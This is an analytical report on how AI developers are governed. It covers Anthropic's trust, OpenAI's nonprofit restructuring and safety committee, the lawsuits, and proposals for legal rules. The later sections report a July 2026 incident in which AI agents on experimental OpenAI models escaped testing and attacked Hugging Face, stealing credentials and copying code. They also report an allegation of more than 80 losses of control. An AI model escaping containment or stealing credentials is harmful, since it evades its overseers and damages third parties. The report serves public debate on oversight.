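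One reply is that employees already have this power, whatever the charter says. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all of its 770 employees threatened to leave, according to Fortune (2026), and the board reinstated him. A trust that tried to remove Anthropic's leaders against the whole staff's wishes would probably face the same threat. A formal vote at least gives the trustees a chance to make their case, and it covers one seat rather than the entire board.

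Another reply is that the founders need restraining less than investors do. Anthropic designed the trust because stockholders elect directors and want profits. The founders' share also takes power over the board away from public investors, so both the trust and the founders can now outvote a fund manager who wants faster growth. For someone who trusts the founders, the two arrangements reinforce each other.

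Giving the founders more votes doesn't answer the original argument, which was that the people who choose directors should have no financial interest in the company. The founders have billions of dollars in it and, like anyone, find it hard to judge their own work. If the danger is that Anthropic's leaders will talk themselves into releasing something they shouldn't, giving them more votes does nothing to prevent it.

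Anthropic's reply, given long before it had public stockholders, is that the trust is an experiment and might fail. It wrote in 2023 that it wasn't ready to hold the trust up as an example for others, and that people rarely get such a design right on the first attempt. Trustees could become careless, feud or insist on something foolish. Because they choose their own successors, Anthropic would be stuck with them if nobody could intervene, as Unilever was for years with the directors of Ben & Jerry's.

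That is a good argument for having some way to repair the trust, but it supports the 85% rule much better than the committee's power over the seventh seat. To reach 85%, nearly everyone has to agree that the trust has failed, which is unlikely over one disputed model. The committee can refuse a single director in the middle of a disagreement, when it is hardest to tell a bad trustee from one who is right but inconvenient. Still, without the committee, three trustees could install a majority of an enormous company's board without anyone's consent, and the founders understandably didn't want that.

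### Who on the trust knows about AI safety?

Mowshowitz also complains that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." In 2023 Anthropic listed AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, ahead of national security, public policy and social enterprise. But none of the four trustees serving in October 2026 is known mainly for work on AI safety. In September Christiano, the best-known safety researcher to have served on the trust, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which oversees Anthropic's main rival.

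The trust's directors don't fill the gap. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have run large organizations, and none of them is an AI researcher.

A defender can point out that trustees choose directors and don't evaluate models. Judging whether a candidate is honest, careful and hard to intimidate takes experience of people more than knowledge of neural networks. The current trustees also have expertise in several of the dangers Anthropic listed. Bernanke knows about economic disruption, and Fontaine and Stubbs know about national security. When Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic wrote that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Few industries have more practice than the drug industry at testing dangerous products before selling them.

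This is a fair defense for most of the trust's work, but it is less convincing in the kind of emergency the trust exists for. In the biological weapons example, the trustees would have to decide whether to back a director who wants to wait, which depends on whether the test results are meaningful. They would hear about the tests mostly from Anthropic's scientists, who work for the executives on the other side of the argument. A trustee who could interpret the results herself would be harder to reassure. The trustees have an empty position they could fill with such a person, and they can ask Anthropic for resources, which could include money for independent advisers.

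## The case for nonprofit control

Only Anthropic and groups of its stockholders can sue the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, so nobody can sue on the public's behalf. Supporters of nonprofit control see this as the main weakness of any mission guardian that a company designs for itself. By contrast, a state attorney general can go to court for the people a charity is supposed to help. In OpenAI's case those people are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

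### Why put a charity in charge?

The fullest statement of this view is an April 2025 open letter from Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of OpenAI's critics. The letter was addressed to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates. Its signatories included ten former OpenAI employees and three Nobel laureates, one of them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

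Supporters of nonprofit control argued that OpenAI had promised to meet a stricter standard than a commercial company must, without claiming that such a company could never build AGI responsibly. The directors of a charity owe a duty to its purpose even if the business it controls never makes a profit, and the attorneys general can enforce that duty. At a public benefit corporation (PBC), only stockholders can sue, so moving control there would take enforcement away from the public and leave it to investors, who have a financial reason to want less public benefit.

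The signatories also argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. They compared OpenAI to a hypothetical nonprofit devoted to safe nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. A foundation can use the money from such a sale to fund hospitals, but not to regain the power to delay a dangerous model.

One objection to nonprofit control is that it achieves little if the company falls behind. OpenAI told a court that all its significant competitors could offer investors and staff conventional equity. The letter responds that OpenAI chose a structure with competitive disadvantages, and that beating its rivals helps humanity only if OpenAI is more trustworthy than they are. It argues that the best reason to trust OpenAI more was its legal duty to the public, which the restructuring would remove.

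That is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI must win, but it doesn't raise any money. The evidence conflicts on whether the old structure put investors off. The newsletter Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* quotes OpenAI telling California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the structure. It also quotes the economist Luigi Zingales, who signed the letter and thought a cap on returns of 100 times the investment hardly limited fundraising.

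Other critics thought the old structure had already failed. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that since at least November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman but was forced to reinstate him, OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit company that a charity controlled only formally.

### From the 2024 plan to the 2025 agreements

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A new PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would own some of its shares and pursue charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI complained that its existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission." Not For Private Gain replied that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever that helped the mission, but could not put those interests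 ahead of it.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, when news of the plan first came out. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. In its announcement, which Lawfare quotes, OpenAI also mentioned hearing from civic leaders.

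OpenAI's reversal is the best evidence for public supervision. xAI had quietly dropped its benefit status a year earlier. OpenAI's leaders wanted a much bigger change, but they had to negotiate because two public officials could have gone to court to stop it.

The critics were only partly satisfied. In a second letter that month, Not For Private Gain (2025) explained why a nonprofit that elects a company's directors has much less power than one that manages the company. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit could make business decisions itself, and the for-profit's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. As a stockholder in a PBC, the nonprofit could do little more than choose directors, who would have to balance the mission against profit no matter who chose them. If a director decided that her duty required a profitable release, the nonprofit could replace her, but her successor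 would have the same duty and might have to make the same choice.

The coalition therefore asked for a clause in the PBC's charter that put the mission first. It got one in October 2025, but only for safety and security.

The table draws on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
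| Who controls the for-profit? | The nonprofit manages it | Its own board and stockholders | Its own board, whose members the nonprofit appoints |
| What comes first? | The mission | Nothing; directors balance | The mission on safety and security; otherwise directors balance |
| What can attorneys general supervise? | The nonprofit's management of the whole business | Almost nothing in the business | The nonprofit's use of its powers, and OpenAI's compliance with the agreements |
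| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | No promise | The company, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |
| What does the nonprofit own? | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profit above investors' caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

### What OpenAI agreed to

Both states promised not to object to the restructuring if OpenAI met certain conditions, but neither formally approved it. Their conditions are nearly the same. The details below come mostly from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on October 27.

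The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, has special voting shares, called Class N, that give it the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group PBC and the power to remove them. Not For Private Gain found in the company's charter that stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If every ordinary share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. A smaller proportion of them would be enough if the Foundation's percentage fell.

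On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors are allowed to consider only the mission. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation may weigh a dangerous model's earnings against the harm it might do.

The rule has two weak points. First, OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security, and the critics wish the rule clearly covered other decisions where profit and the mission can conflict, such as lobbying. Second, the mission can be an argument for speed. A director who believes that AGI will go better if OpenAI builds it first can vote for a risky release without considering stockholders at all.

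The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, not the company's. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model satisfies the company's own risk thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable veto.

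The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The first chair under the agreement is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. A September 2024 board resolution sets out the committee's powers in more detail, but OpenAI had not published it a year after the restructuring talks began, and critics were still asking for it in September 2026.

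The OpenAI Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a reduction in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. This gives the attorney general time to hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, and go to court if necessary, but it doesn't give him a veto. OpenAI's senior executives must also be available to meet his office every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission every year.

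Within a year, at least one Foundation director besides Kolter had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Everyone else could sit on both boards, provided they took annual training on how their two sets of duties differ.

A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, meaning they don't work for OpenAI and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who qualifies.

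### Who owns OpenAI

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI. These are the latest figures on OpenAI's structure page, but they are probably out of date. The Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) reports that OpenAI secured another $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of about $852 billion including the new money. If all of it bought new shares, and neither the Foundation nor Microsoft bought any, those shares would make up about 14% of the company, and the Foundation's stake would have fallen to about 22% and Microsoft's to about 23%.

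The OpenAI Foundation can keep control with a smaller stake because its Class N shares carry the right to appoint directors. The size of the stake matters more for the Foundation's wealth. In the 2025 deal, it gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps.

Whether the Foundation gained by exchanging its claim on profits above the caps for a 26% stake depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Obsolete describes the kind of future OpenAI designed the caps for, a scenario based on the economist Anton Korinek's estimates in which AGI makes the company worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps, the nonprofit would have received the overwhelming majority of that and Microsoft less than 1%. A 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion. If OpenAI instead becomes a very large technology company without reaching that scale, the Foundation is probably better off with the stake, since profits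 might never have reached the caps.

The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to prefer fast growth when caution might serve the public better. The same concern could apply to the Foundation's 26% stake because the Foundation, unlike Anthropic's trust, gains financially when the company does.

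### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, argued in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the more the company succeeds, the more the nonprofit will have to spend on its mission, starting with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks. He called this arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today."

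On paper, there is a case that the nonprofit controls OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the company's directors, while Anthropic's trust elects only four of Anthropic's seven. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, and two attorneys general can enforce the arrangement.

However, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says this keeps the mission and commercial success moving together and is meant "to avoid fragmented governance." That is a reasonable aim for a business, since a company whose two boards disagree may take months to make decisions, and OpenAI had already been through one disastrous boardroom fight. But a supervisor who never disagrees with the company adds little, and the critics wanted a second board because it might sometimes object.

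### The first year

On September 9, 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee. He serves only on the Foundation's board, so his appointment satisfied the condition about seven weeks before the deadline. He also knows far more about AI safety than most corporate directors, which meets one of the critics' requests.

The Foundation now has 11 directors, and nine of them are also directors of the company, so the Foundation's power over the company's directors is held mostly by those directors themselves. The other two, Christiano and Kolter, would need four of the nine to join them before the Foundation could dismiss anyone from the company's board.

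Not For Private Gain points out that if most of the directors are loyal primarily to the company, the Foundation's voting rights mainly strengthen those directors against large stockholders such as Microsoft. The *Financial Times* had reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights to defend against a hostile takeover by Elon Musk.

The best evidence that the safety committee does something is Kolter's own testimony. In May 2026 he testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody at OpenAI had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the testimony in a review of the first year, found this encouraging but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. The delays could have been a few days or several months, and some may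 have come before the restructuring.

A much harder test came in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI did not realize for a week that its own models were responsible. In late June, its staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required."

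Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings, and OpenAI has said only that the committee will oversee the investigation. The power to halt a release does little to prevent damage that happens before a release is proposed. But the committee's authority also covers the development of models, so it could probably have stopped the tests if it had known enough.

The committee's most likely problem is a lack of information. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Under the California agreement, the company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, without charge, and the Foundation's board decides if they disagree. The Foundation could therefore ask for a full-time safety staff now. Taylor testified that the nonprofit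 was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety," which suggests that he doesn't see much need for such a staff.

The same review checked OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments, as of September 2026, before Christiano's appointment:

| Verdict | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
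| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |

The three possible breaches concerned the mission-only rule, resources for the Foundation, and the independence of the company's directors. The reviewers classed the largest group as "presumed compliant," meaning they saw no sign of a breach but had no way to check. OpenAI had not yet published its first annual report, which might have settled some of these points.

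The Foundation has been easier to judge as a charity. At the end of 2025 its equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion, and it had made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity* (2026). The grants equaled about 0.02% of the value of those holdings, although the Foundation had held the new shares for only two months. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year.

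### The critics' report card

A website called the OpenAI Report Card gave a harsher verdict in October 2026. EyesOnOpenAI probably wrote it, since the site refers to "our" May 2026 letter to Bonta and EyesOnOpenAI sent him one that month. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes the group as a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations.

According to the card, OpenAI "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent." It calls Christiano's appointment a last-minute public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. The timing makes that plausible, but Christiano is qualified, and what he does as a director matters more than why he was appointed.

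The stronger evidence concerns conflicts of interest. About two months after the California agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held personal stakes. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. These ties don't prove that anyone acted improperly, but they make it seem lenient to let OpenAI decide which of its own directors are independent.

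The card is less reliable on safety. It says OpenAI removed safety from its mission during the restructuring, while Not For Private Gain rates the mission unchanged. The disagreement seems to be about which document defines the mission. The nonprofit's 2020 articles already omitted the word "safe" from its purpose of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity," but the old for-profit's operating agreement had promised "safe artificial general intelligence." The card's summary also says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, although the card's own details spread the dissolutions over roughly two years.

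OpenAI answers the complaint about overlapping boards by arguing that separate boards would fragment governance. It had also promised only two directors who would serve solely on the Foundation's board, and it kept that promise. If two are too few, the attorneys general who accepted that number are partly at fault.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta has since sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

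Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which he could have used against a company with no charity above it, so the case does not prove that public supervision works. In the complaint, he also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, a year of regular meetings under the 2025 agreement had not given him the information he needed. No court has yet tested these allegations.

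### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, an early OpenAI donor, tried to enforce its mission himself by suing OpenAI and its leaders in federal court in California in 2024 (*Musk v. Altman*). He argued that they had taken donations for a charity and then abandoned its purpose to build a business. Because he also had a competing business, xAI, OpenAI could easily question his motives.

Private citizens usually can't sue to enforce a charity's purpose, since that is the attorney general's job. Obsolete reported in October 2025 that the judge had made clear she could block OpenAI's restructuring if Musk had the right to sue. The case went to trial in spring 2026 and produced much of what the public knows about the safety committee, including the testimony of Kolter and Taylor.

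Musk lost because he sued too late. Courts dismiss late claims whether or not the defendant did anything wrong, so the dismissal did not establish that OpenAI had kept its promises to its donors. It also could not settle much about the October 2025 restructuring, which OpenAI completed more than a year after Musk sued.

The attorneys general did not settle the question either. Not For Private Gain had argued that giving up control would be *ultra vires* (beyond the nonprofit's legal powers) because it threatened the charitable purpose. Legal experts told Obsolete that OpenAI should have had to prove that the restructuring would advance its mission. No court has ruled on either argument. Bonta agreed not to object, provided OpenAI's information was accurate, and expressly reserved all his rights. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI asked him to revisit the deal in light of the trial.

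Bonta and Jennings are best placed to reopen the deal, but they also negotiated it. Both are elected, and OpenAI is one of the most powerful companies in California. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that its executives discussed leaving the state if they didn't get their way. The first condition in California's agreement, ahead of anything about safety, is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters there. Although attorneys general can represent humanity in court, only voters in their own states can vote them out.

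## The case for public rules over company form

California and Delaware could bargain with OpenAI because it had started as a charity. They lack that leverage over its main rivals, which were never charities. People who favor public rules find this arbitrary, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is equally dangerous whatever legal form its developer chose. They want the law to impose the same duties on every developer.

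They also doubt that company structures restrain the right people. The student editors of the *Harvard Law Review* made this argument in an unsigned 2025 chapter, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*.

### How companies lose their social commitments

The editors started from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use "amoral drift" to mean the tendency of public companies to drop social commitments over time. It works in four steps:

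1. A bidder offers to buy a company at a premium, planning to raise profits by dropping an expensive commitment, such as a promise to pollute less.
2. Each stockholder weighs the extra money against the social damage, but counts the damage only as far as his own decision affects the outcome.
3. When thousands of people own the stock, hardly anyone's decision matters, so even stockholders who dislike the plan sell.
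4. Directors who want to keep control foresee this and drop the commitment themselves.

Suppose a stockholder owns 1,000 shares and the bid is $10 a share above the market price, so he would gain $10,000 by selling. He would give up $50,000 to prevent the damage, but he sees only a 1 in 10,000 chance that his shares will decide the result. The damage counts for just $5 to him, so he sells.

Hart and Zingales add that directors often believe they have a legal duty to maximize stockholders' returns, which produces the same result without a bidder. A founder can resist by writing the commitment into the charter, issuing shares with unequal voting rights, or installing a board like a charitable foundation's. All of these take power from stockholders, and OpenAI and Anthropic adopted versions of them.

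### Staff and suppliers who own stock

The law review's editors think OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong group. When the editors wrote, both companies were private and didn't have many small stockholders who might sell to a bidder. More pressure came from "superstakeholders", the editors' term for employees and technology suppliers who have a large stake in future profits and provide something the company can't do without.

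AI startups need scarce researchers and enormous computing power but can't pay for all of it in cash, and banks rarely lend to such risky businesses. The startups therefore pay partly in stock, which makes the researchers and computing suppliers superstakeholders.

Employees who own a lot of stock will accept more risk, because success could make them rich. An engineer paid only a salary has reason to prefer a stable employer, since she would lose her job if the company failed and gain little if it succeeded spectacularly. AI researchers also have less to fear from failure than most employees, because competitors are eager to hire them.

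Staff and suppliers have more leverage than an ordinary investor, who can only vote or sell. Staff can leave together, and a supplier can withhold computing power. Sam Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. A board that doesn't answer to investors may not notice how strongly staff and suppliers feel until it has to choose between giving in and losing the company.

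The editors' main example is OpenAI in November 2023, when its staff and Microsoft forced the board to take Altman back. The employees had a lot of money at stake. Three months later they sold stock at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

The editors admit they can only speculate about what happened inside OpenAI. Employees may have backed Altman out of loyalty, or because they thought the board had behaved badly. Staff also don't always push for profit. In an open letter quoted by the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras, current and former employees of AI companies wrote that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough, and complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public.

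Still, the theory fits Anthropic's new structure well. Amazon and Google supply much of the company's computing power, and employees, many of whom own stock, could settle a dispute over the seventh board seat.

### What the law review recommends

One remedy in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* is to make employees' stock depend on safety. Companies already use "performance share units", which typically deliver a variable number of shares after three years. An engineer might receive 1,500 shares if the company met its safety goals, but only 500 if it had a serious accident.

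Someone would have to decide whether the company had met the goals, and a board that had already drifted from its mission could set easy ones. The editors would prefer an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. Timing is harder to fix, because a three-year award can't penalize a researcher for a disaster ten years later, and few recruits would wait that long to be paid.

The other remedy is to borrow from investors who care about the mission, then pay staff and suppliers in cash. The editors describe two kinds of debt:

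- **Corporate social responsibility bonds.** The company doesn't have to repay them if it meets its social goals.
- **FLY paper (flexible low-yield paper).** This is cheap debt that turns into stock if the founders abandon the mission. If a company has 100 million shares and the debt converts into 25 million more, every existing owner's percentage falls by a fifth, so staff who own stock have a reason not to push for the change.

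Investors are unlikely to buy enough of this debt to fund AI companies. The editors' more general objection is that these remedies work only on people who already care about the danger. A researcher who thinks it is exaggerated can join a less careful company, and an investor who agrees with her can fund it.

The chapter concludes that citizens who consider AI a serious threat "should not leave it to private ordering to solve the problem." Private ordering means the arrangements companies make for themselves through charters and contracts. The chapter gives good reasons to think company structures are insufficient, but it does not propose a particular law or regulator, or show that public rules would do better.

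### From voluntary promises to legal duties

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who voted to dismiss Altman when they were OpenAI directors, reached a similar conclusion from experience. In a 2024 article in *The Economist*, quoted by TIME, they praised private efforts to develop AI responsibly but predicted that without outside oversight, self-regulation "will end up unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives."

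They are not neutral, since it is more comfortable to blame the structure than their own handling of the dismissal. But they failed to resist investors even though few directors have had a stronger legal position for doing so.

The word "unenforceable" also fits the public benefit corporation (PBC). Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that this form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate."

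Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, thought Anthropic had designed its structure well, but told TIME that such structures were "extremely illegitimate" as a way to govern AGI. This objection would apply even if Anthropic's trustees made excellent decisions, because the public never chose them. Gabriela Ramos similarly argues in *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* that democracies can't leave the defense of their values to private companies.

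Lawsuits after the fact may not be enough. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion to settle accusations that it had knowingly designed addictive products that harmed children. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research organization, said in Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026) that society can't rely on fines after the harm and needs rules beforehand.

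### What outsiders can do at a listed company

Lévesque's November 2026 report for AI Now found that company structure alone does not make AI developers keep to their missions. The third part of the report covers ways to enforce those missions. In *Coming Soon*, the report's announcement, Lévesque (2026) names two that become available when a company goes public: stockholder activism and the accountability requirements of securities law. But Lévesque also expects going public to weaken companies' incentives to put the mission first.

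Securities law requires a listed company to disclose its finances, its main risks and who controls it. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements that matter to them. If a company said it stopped training whenever a test revealed a certain danger, but secretly kept training, investors who lost money when the truth came out might have a valid claim.

Disclosure has already helped, because Anthropic's October filing revealed the size of the stockholder vote needed to abolish the trust. According to ProMarket (2024), AI laboratories serious about a social mission should have been volunteering such information all along, including their charters, major contracts and dealings with insiders.

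Securities law "demands candor without dictating substance," the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) said in a lecture. It allows a company to release a dangerous model if the company describes the danger honestly. Any damages go to investors, not to the people the model harms.

Stockholder activism looks even weaker. At Anthropic, the founders' special share can outvote all the Class A stockholders together. Insurance Journal (2026) describes a similar obstacle at Meta and Alphabet. It also reports that Investors for Paris Compliance, a Canadian group that tried to hold companies to their voluntary climate promises, was closing after finding that investor pressure "only works at the margins."

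Activists in the United States also have fewer chances to make their case. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that far fewer environmental and social proposals reached a vote in 2025, partly because of action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

An advocacy group could also buy the $2 million of Anthropic stock it needs to sue the directors. Even if it lost the suit, it might obtain internal documents.

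### A safety committee required by law

Other critics of the hybrids want to change company law. Fan and Nguyen propose that states require every AI startup's board to have an AI Safety Committee of three independent directors with expertise in AI safety. The committee would monitor the technology's risks with help from inside and outside experts, require regular audits, and recommend company rules to the full board.

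The proposal is modeled on the audit committee, a group of directors who oversee a listed company's accounts. Fan and Nguyen accept that startups need their money to build AI models, but think the danger justifies the cost.

Unlike a voluntary structure, a legal requirement would cover ordinary companies, and a founder couldn't quietly drop it as xAI dropped its benefit status. But the committee would be fairly weak. It would make recommendations to a board that stockholders elect, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release. Fan and Nguyen describe the proposed committee's purpose as making safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders."

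The requirement also poses practical problems. If all 96 startups in The Information's count had to comply, they would have to fill 288 seats with safety experts, although one person could serve on several boards. American companies can also incorporate in a state where they do no business, so a startup could avoid one state's requirement by incorporating in another. Federal rules on audit committees are harder to avoid because they apply to companies listed on US exchanges wherever they are incorporated.

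### A European company form

*The Governance of AI Companies* (Oudin and Groza, 2024) finds that company law in France, Germany and Italy limits how far founders can combine profit with a public purpose. It recommends a new European Union company form for AI and other innovative firms.

Oudin has since become doubtful about new European forms in general. *The Promises and Perils of a 28th Regime for European Innovative Companies* (Oudin, 2025) points out that the European Company, proposed in 1970, took three decades to arrive and was much weaker than planned, and that two later projects collapsed. Even if a new form passed, national courts would interpret it in different ways, so Oudin now prefers smaller changes to existing national forms.

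The European Commission nonetheless proposed a company form called EU Inc. in March 2026, though not the one Oudin and Groza had in mind. *New proposed company form*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that any company could choose it, whatever its size or business, and that it is meant to help companies start, grow and attract investment.

Some supporters of social enterprise want to add a mission. According to Pioneers Post's *Will you be able to mission-lock your company* (2026), amendments would create an EU-wide status for steward-owned companies, in which people committed to the company's purpose keep control of it and can't simply sell it to the highest bidder. In July it was unclear whether the amendments would survive.

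Even if they do, the status would mainly help founders who already want a restriction. Mistral's founders could have adopted France's existing mission status but did not.

### When the law arrives too late

Teodora Groza, Oudin's co-author, offers the best reply to people who would rely on public rules. In Verfassungsblog's *Musk v. Altman* (2026), she argues that rules about AI products miss the decisions that matter most, such as what to research, how much risk to accept and when to slow down. Companies make these decisions long before a product exists. By the time a government has written and enforced a rule, the technology has changed.

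The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in internal tests, so a rule that applied only when OpenAI released a product would not have prevented it.

But laws can cover earlier decisions if legislators write them to. Fan and Nguyen describe President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which called for developers to tell the government about planned training runs above 10^26 calculations. They note that no agency put disclosure rules into effect before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This supports Groza's complaint about speed, but it doesn't show that the law can't cover early decisions.

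Groza doesn't trust voluntary structures either, because OpenAI's gave way under commercial pressure. She suggests putting legally required safeguards inside the companies:

- safety boards with independent experts
- observers whom a regulator appoints
- "golden shares" that give a public authority a direct say in some decisions

An observer could learn about a worrying test before the company planned a release, information California's attorney general says he struggled to get from OpenAI. Golden shares would be harder to introduce because the EU's highest court has ruled against several that national governments held in privatized companies.

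Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would put the duty on individuals instead. She thinks government lacks the agility and expertise to solve the problem alone, and proposes requiring engineers to hold a license to build commercial AI products. This could address the law review's worry about employees with stock, because an engineer who might lose her license has a personal reason to refuse dangerous work. But a self-regulating profession may also protect its members.

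### Whether the two approaches compete

Company form and public rules compete if a reassuring form makes politicians less willing to legislate. In *Big Tech's Big Lie*, De Brún and Satija call public benefit status a "mirage of altruism" that helps companies avoid regulation. That is plausible, but it is hard to name an AI law that failed because a developer was a public benefit corporation. Toner and McCauley welcomed private efforts while also asking for government action.

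Public rules could also make mission protections easier to keep. Suppose a board wants to delay a model's release by six months for testing, and its staff threaten to leave for a competitor that will release sooner. If the law requires the competitor to do the same tests, the staff have less to gain by leaving. The effect is weaker if the competitor is in a country without the rule.

Company form affects how a developer uses the freedom a law leaves it. A 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Each developer writes its own framework, so the board's priorities influence how strict the framework is.

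Enforcement is growing. In November 2026, New York's attorney general set up a unit to protect residents from harm by AI, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026). The same month, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) told clients to expect more scrutiny from Congress and to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments."

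That is sensible legal advice, but if officials start holding companies to their promises, cautious companies will promise less. A law that requires a safety framework makes them promise something, though they can still promise as little as the law allows.

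## Whether mission protections survive the need for money

The public's need for outside rules depends partly on how well AI companies' own protections hold up. Critics of OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures expect mission protections to last only until a company needs more money than it can raise with them in place. Defenders think investors will accept many restrictions to own part of a company that is growing fast enough.

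The critics' main evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was responsible for protecting the company's mission, fired Sam Altman. The decision threatened a lot of people's money, and the board had to reverse it within days. Defenders can point to Anthropic's stock market listing three years later, when investors paid a record sum for shares that gave them almost no say in the company.

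### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The four were chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The other two members were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

The nonprofit's directors had a clear legal right to fire Altman. They controlled the capped-profit company and chose their own successors, so they needed nobody's consent, and no investor or employee could vote them out. OpenAI had advised its investors to think of their money as something close to a donation. Altman had said publicly five months earlier that it was important that the board could fire him.

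The directors said they fired Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with them, as Stokel-Walker recounts, but they gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

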